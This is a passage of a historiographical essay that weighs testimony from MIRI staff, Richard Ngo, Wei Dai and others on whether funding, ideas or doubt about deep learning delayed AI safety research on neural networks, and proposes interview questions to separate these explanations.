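Yudkowsky's remark is valuable because it dates from 2013. It is embarrassing now, but it did him no harm then, so it is not an admission. Soares's 2020 statement was an admission, but outsiders have to trust his account of why the project failed.

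These rules matter most for fundraising posts, which are meant to persuade readers that the research is sound and that money is short. A group would make both claims whether framing or resources had held it back, so they hardly help to separate the two explanations. Details that could have been left out are more useful. In *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, which sought $6 million, MIRI wrote that generous support in 2020 and 2021 had made fundraisers unnecessary for six years. That fits its tax filings and weakens any claim that it was short of money in those years.

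In the comments on the post, a reader asked for a list of MIRI's projects and their costs. A MIRI staff member replied that MIRI doesn't usually have a fixed budget to divide up, but asks whether something is worth doing and then looks for the resources. If this is accurate, ideas came before money, as the framing explanation predicts. But the description is flattering, and it may not apply to 2014, when MIRI spent less than $1 million.

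The post also simplifies MIRI's history by describing technical research as its main focus from 2000 to about 2022, although MIRI concentrated on public outreach until 2013. The staff member called agent foundations "a slam dunk" and a research push in 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet", even though the push had produced essentially nothing. By the end of 2020, Soares had already reported that MIRI's main project had failed, so the later account either has the dates slightly wrong or refers to another project.

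### Ngo's retrospectives and Wei Dai's reply

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, published two long retrospectives on the field in 2026. In the second, *What just happened?*, he argues that researchers used safety to justify work that mainly made AI more capable. He dates the move towards practical, experimental research to about the time OpenAI started and Open Philanthropy became active. He attributes the change mainly to Paul Christiano's arguments, though the timing would also fit an explanation based on funding.

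Ngo concentrates on Christiano partly because Christiano wrote so much publicly. He thinks Carl Shulman, another early researcher, had similar ideas but published them much later, and that Dario Amodei never released a long document from about 2018 on the power of scaling up computing. This uneven record affects any history of the turn. People write down their arguments but rarely the experiments they couldn't afford, so the surviving texts may make ideas look more important than they were.

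Ngo has a stake in the outcome, because he is now enthusiastic about agent foundations as a way to align neural networks and so has reason to think that the field gave up theory too readily. When he reread an old post that questioned the field's silence about AI companies, he found that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, and writes of "how sycophantic my past self was". The website recorded the vote, but the reason is his reconstruction. He gives arguments for his present view and attributes his earlier one to a personal weakness, as Gilbert and Mulkay's biochemists did when they compared their own views with those of colleagues they thought mistaken.

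Ngo believes that the aim of advancing safety faster than AI's general abilities did little to guide MIRI, and was at first only a background consideration for the field. But in 2014, Soares and Fallenstein gave a version of this aim as a reason for limiting their agenda to tools for aligned systems. They may not have followed the principle in practice, but their text makes it harder to dismiss fear of speeding up AI as a cause of the late turn to deep learning.

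Ngo also repeats a claim about resources. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. On this view, researchers lacked capable models. Amodei was leading the effort to build larger ones, so the statement served his interests, and he made it after the turn to deep learning had begun.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about decision theory and AI risk, gave a different account of MIRI in a reply to Ngo's first retrospective. Dai wrote that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, the money would have paid for a small team to try to build a self-improving AI. When Ngo asked for a source, Dai cited a plan that MIRI had stated in about 2013, the lack of any clear retraction until much later, and a conversation with Jessica Taylor some time after 2016. As Dai remembered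 it, Taylor had said that MIRI was recruiting people for a serious push towards general AI.

Taylor, who worked at MIRI, is the only eyewitness in this chain. In the second retrospective, Ngo wrote that his "understanding" was that MIRI had tried to build such an AI itself, and he referred readers to Dai's comment. Dai and Ngo both rely on Taylor's report, so their accounts are not independent evidence. Dai was also arguing that people in general, and MIRI in particular, are bad at strategy, and Ngo suspected that this had led Dai to overstate the case.

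The budget Soares described to Open Philanthropy in 2016 included no project to build general AI. But he was addressing a sceptical funder, so the omission is weak evidence against what Dai remembered. MIRI's later search for an alternative to gradient descent fits part of Dai's claim, which is therefore more plausible for the years after 2016 than for 2016 itself. If Dai is right, extra money would have gone to MIRI's own AI design rather than to experiments on deep networks, which counts against the idea that a lack of resources alone caused the delay.

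### Did MIRI bet against deep learning?

In a LessWrong discussion in about 2021, a critic wrote that MIRI had bet heavily against deep learning and lost. Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, agreed that MIRI had bet against deep learning, in two senses. Before deep learning took off, Yudkowsky had not expected neural networks to matter much, and thought other methods would reach milestones such as mastering Go. MIRI also believed that nobody could make deep learning safe in time, so it looked for kinds of AI that would be easier to align, though it thought it would probably fail. Bensinger did not accept that MIRI had lost the second bet, because it was still just as pessimistic about aligning neural networks.

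The first bet was a forecast about what neural networks could do, so it counts as doubt about deep learning. The second was a judgement about which research was worthwhile, which is part of framing. A group that had made only the first bet should have changed course once neural networks succeeded. MIRI made both, and in 2018 it was still looking for an alternative to neural networks. Bensinger's account is credible where he concedes a failed forecast, because the admission did not help MIRI.

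Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, gave a different account in a comment on the 2025 fundraising post. He wrote that Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about how people would build advanced AI, and that the choice between deep learning and symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules and symbols, was "never a crux". Sabien was defending his employer in front of possible donors, and he warned that he could not speak for Yudkowsky with authority.

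The older texts only partly support Yudkowsky. In 2008 he wrote that traditional symbolic AI would not produce general intelligence even on "a computer the size of the moon", so he was not simply on its side. But he did take a position when he said in 2013 that neural networks had "lost", even though he thought better of the newer deep networks. In a 2023 interview he also admitted that GPT-4 had gone further than he had expected this kind of AI to go. Some of his doubt about deep learning therefore lasted for years after the turn, which makes it hard to attribute all of MIRI's choices to framing.

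Sabien was mainly discussing whether advanced AI is dangerous, which someone can believe regardless of how the AI is built. What research to do is a separate question, because nobody can experiment on a kind of AI that does not exist. Still, if the success of deep learning left MIRI's main conclusions unchanged, as Sabien believes, that is close to the framing explanation. The critic Clara Collier, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, also observed that MIRI's central argument had stayed the same, but unlike Sabien, she thinks MIRI should have changed its mind.

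### A memory that its owner corrected

Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on the effective altruism community's EA Forum, seemed to have better evidence. In one comment she recalled a Facebook exchange in about 2017 in which Yudkowsky told her that symbolic AI would lead to general AI and deep learning would not. In the discussion of MIRI's fundraiser, she dated the exchange to 2015 or 2016. In a third comment she gave 2015 to 2017 and wrote that she remembered it "so vividly" partly because she had talked to him herself.

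Another commenter called the claim made up and quoted the 2008 text. Bouchard stood by her memory and said Yudkowsky might have changed his mind after 2008 or meant something else by "symbolic AI". Someone then asked her to find the original exchange.

On 18 January 2026, after finding the old Facebook comments, Bouchard added a correction to her posts, saying she had misremembered "some important details" and asking readers to treat her account as unreliable. She struck out what she had said about Yudkowsky's preference for symbolic AI, along with her conclusion that he had later switched to deep learning without explaining why. She also dated the exchanges to between 2016 and 2018 and named Bensinger as a second person she had been talking to. She may have attributed one man's words to the other, but her summary could also have become inaccurate without such a mix-up.

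A 2023 LessWrong post seems to contain the same story, including the phrase "royal road to AGI". In that version, the writer had only read the discussion and remembered the part about symbolic AI "less clearly" than the rest. If Bouchard wrote both, the memory became more definite over time.

Bouchard's correction deserves more trust than the original claim because it weakened her own case that Yudkowsky does not admit mistakes. She is also hostile to the culture of LessWrong, where many of MIRI's supporters write. In *Yarrow's Quick takes* (2023), a collection of short posts that she has added to since that year, she describes her "repugnance, horror, and anger" towards it. Without the original claim, there is less evidence that Yudkowsky rejected deep learning as late as 2017, and the forecasts that MIRI revised that April suggest that he did not.

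### Who and what is missing

Most of these accounts come from people who stayed in the field or wrote about it in public. Suppose 40 people might have worked on neural network safety in 2014. Ten joined the field, and eight of them now say that ideas kept them on theory. The other 30 stayed away, 24 because nobody could pay them and six because they disliked the field's picture of AI. An interviewer who spoke only to the ten would conclude that ideas were the obstacle for 80%, but the share among all 40 would be 35% (14 people).

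A research associate who joined MIRI in about 2010, while working at Google, had hoped to do the mathematics of decision theory. He found less of it than he wanted and a great many emails about saving the world, and he left within the year. He still loves agent foundations, but regards it as "only" an extremely enjoyable field with little connection to the AI that companies are building. He has reason to make the field sound important, since he contributed a main result on cooperation between programs. His account suggests that taste drew some people to theory, regardless of their resources.

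Critics may keep quiet too. In December 2025, after readers voted down her comments on a post about MIRI, the EA Forum's software limited Bouchard to one comment a day. She wrote that such limits made her reluctant to criticise certain organisations. Ngo believes that fear of criticising powerful people kept many researchers silent. The missing private records include Amodei's document, MIRI's unpublished research, old mailing lists and the replies of people who turned down jobs. Emails from 2013 would be especially useful, because the people who wrote them didn't know how deep learning would turn out or that historians would be interested.

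### What an interviewer should ask

Nisbett and Wilson's results suggest asking about events before reasons. Four questions would help to separate the hypotheses:

- Which experiments on neural networks did you consider before 2016, and what happened to them? A plan that failed for lack of an engineer would support the resource explanation. If nobody had considered any, framing or doubt about deep learning would be more likely.
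- Did anyone offer you hardware or the help of a machine-learning engineer, and what did you do? People held back only by resources should have accepted and started experiments. A refusal would mean that something else was in the way.
- When did you first want to run such experiments, and what did you do over the next six months? Someone with little money who soon ran a small experiment had probably been held back by framing. Someone who tried and got stuck may have faced two obstacles, each of them enough to cause the delay.
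- In 2014, how likely did you think it was that neural networks would lead to general AI, and did you write this down? A researcher who thought it likely and still chose theory was not acting out of doubt about deep learning.

The interviewer should ask the same questions of people who turned down jobs at MIRI and applicants MIRI rejected. Ideally, the interviewer would also speak to each person separately and show them documents from the time only after they have answered. Any difference between a person's answers and what they said in those documents would then give a rough measure of how far their memory had drifted.
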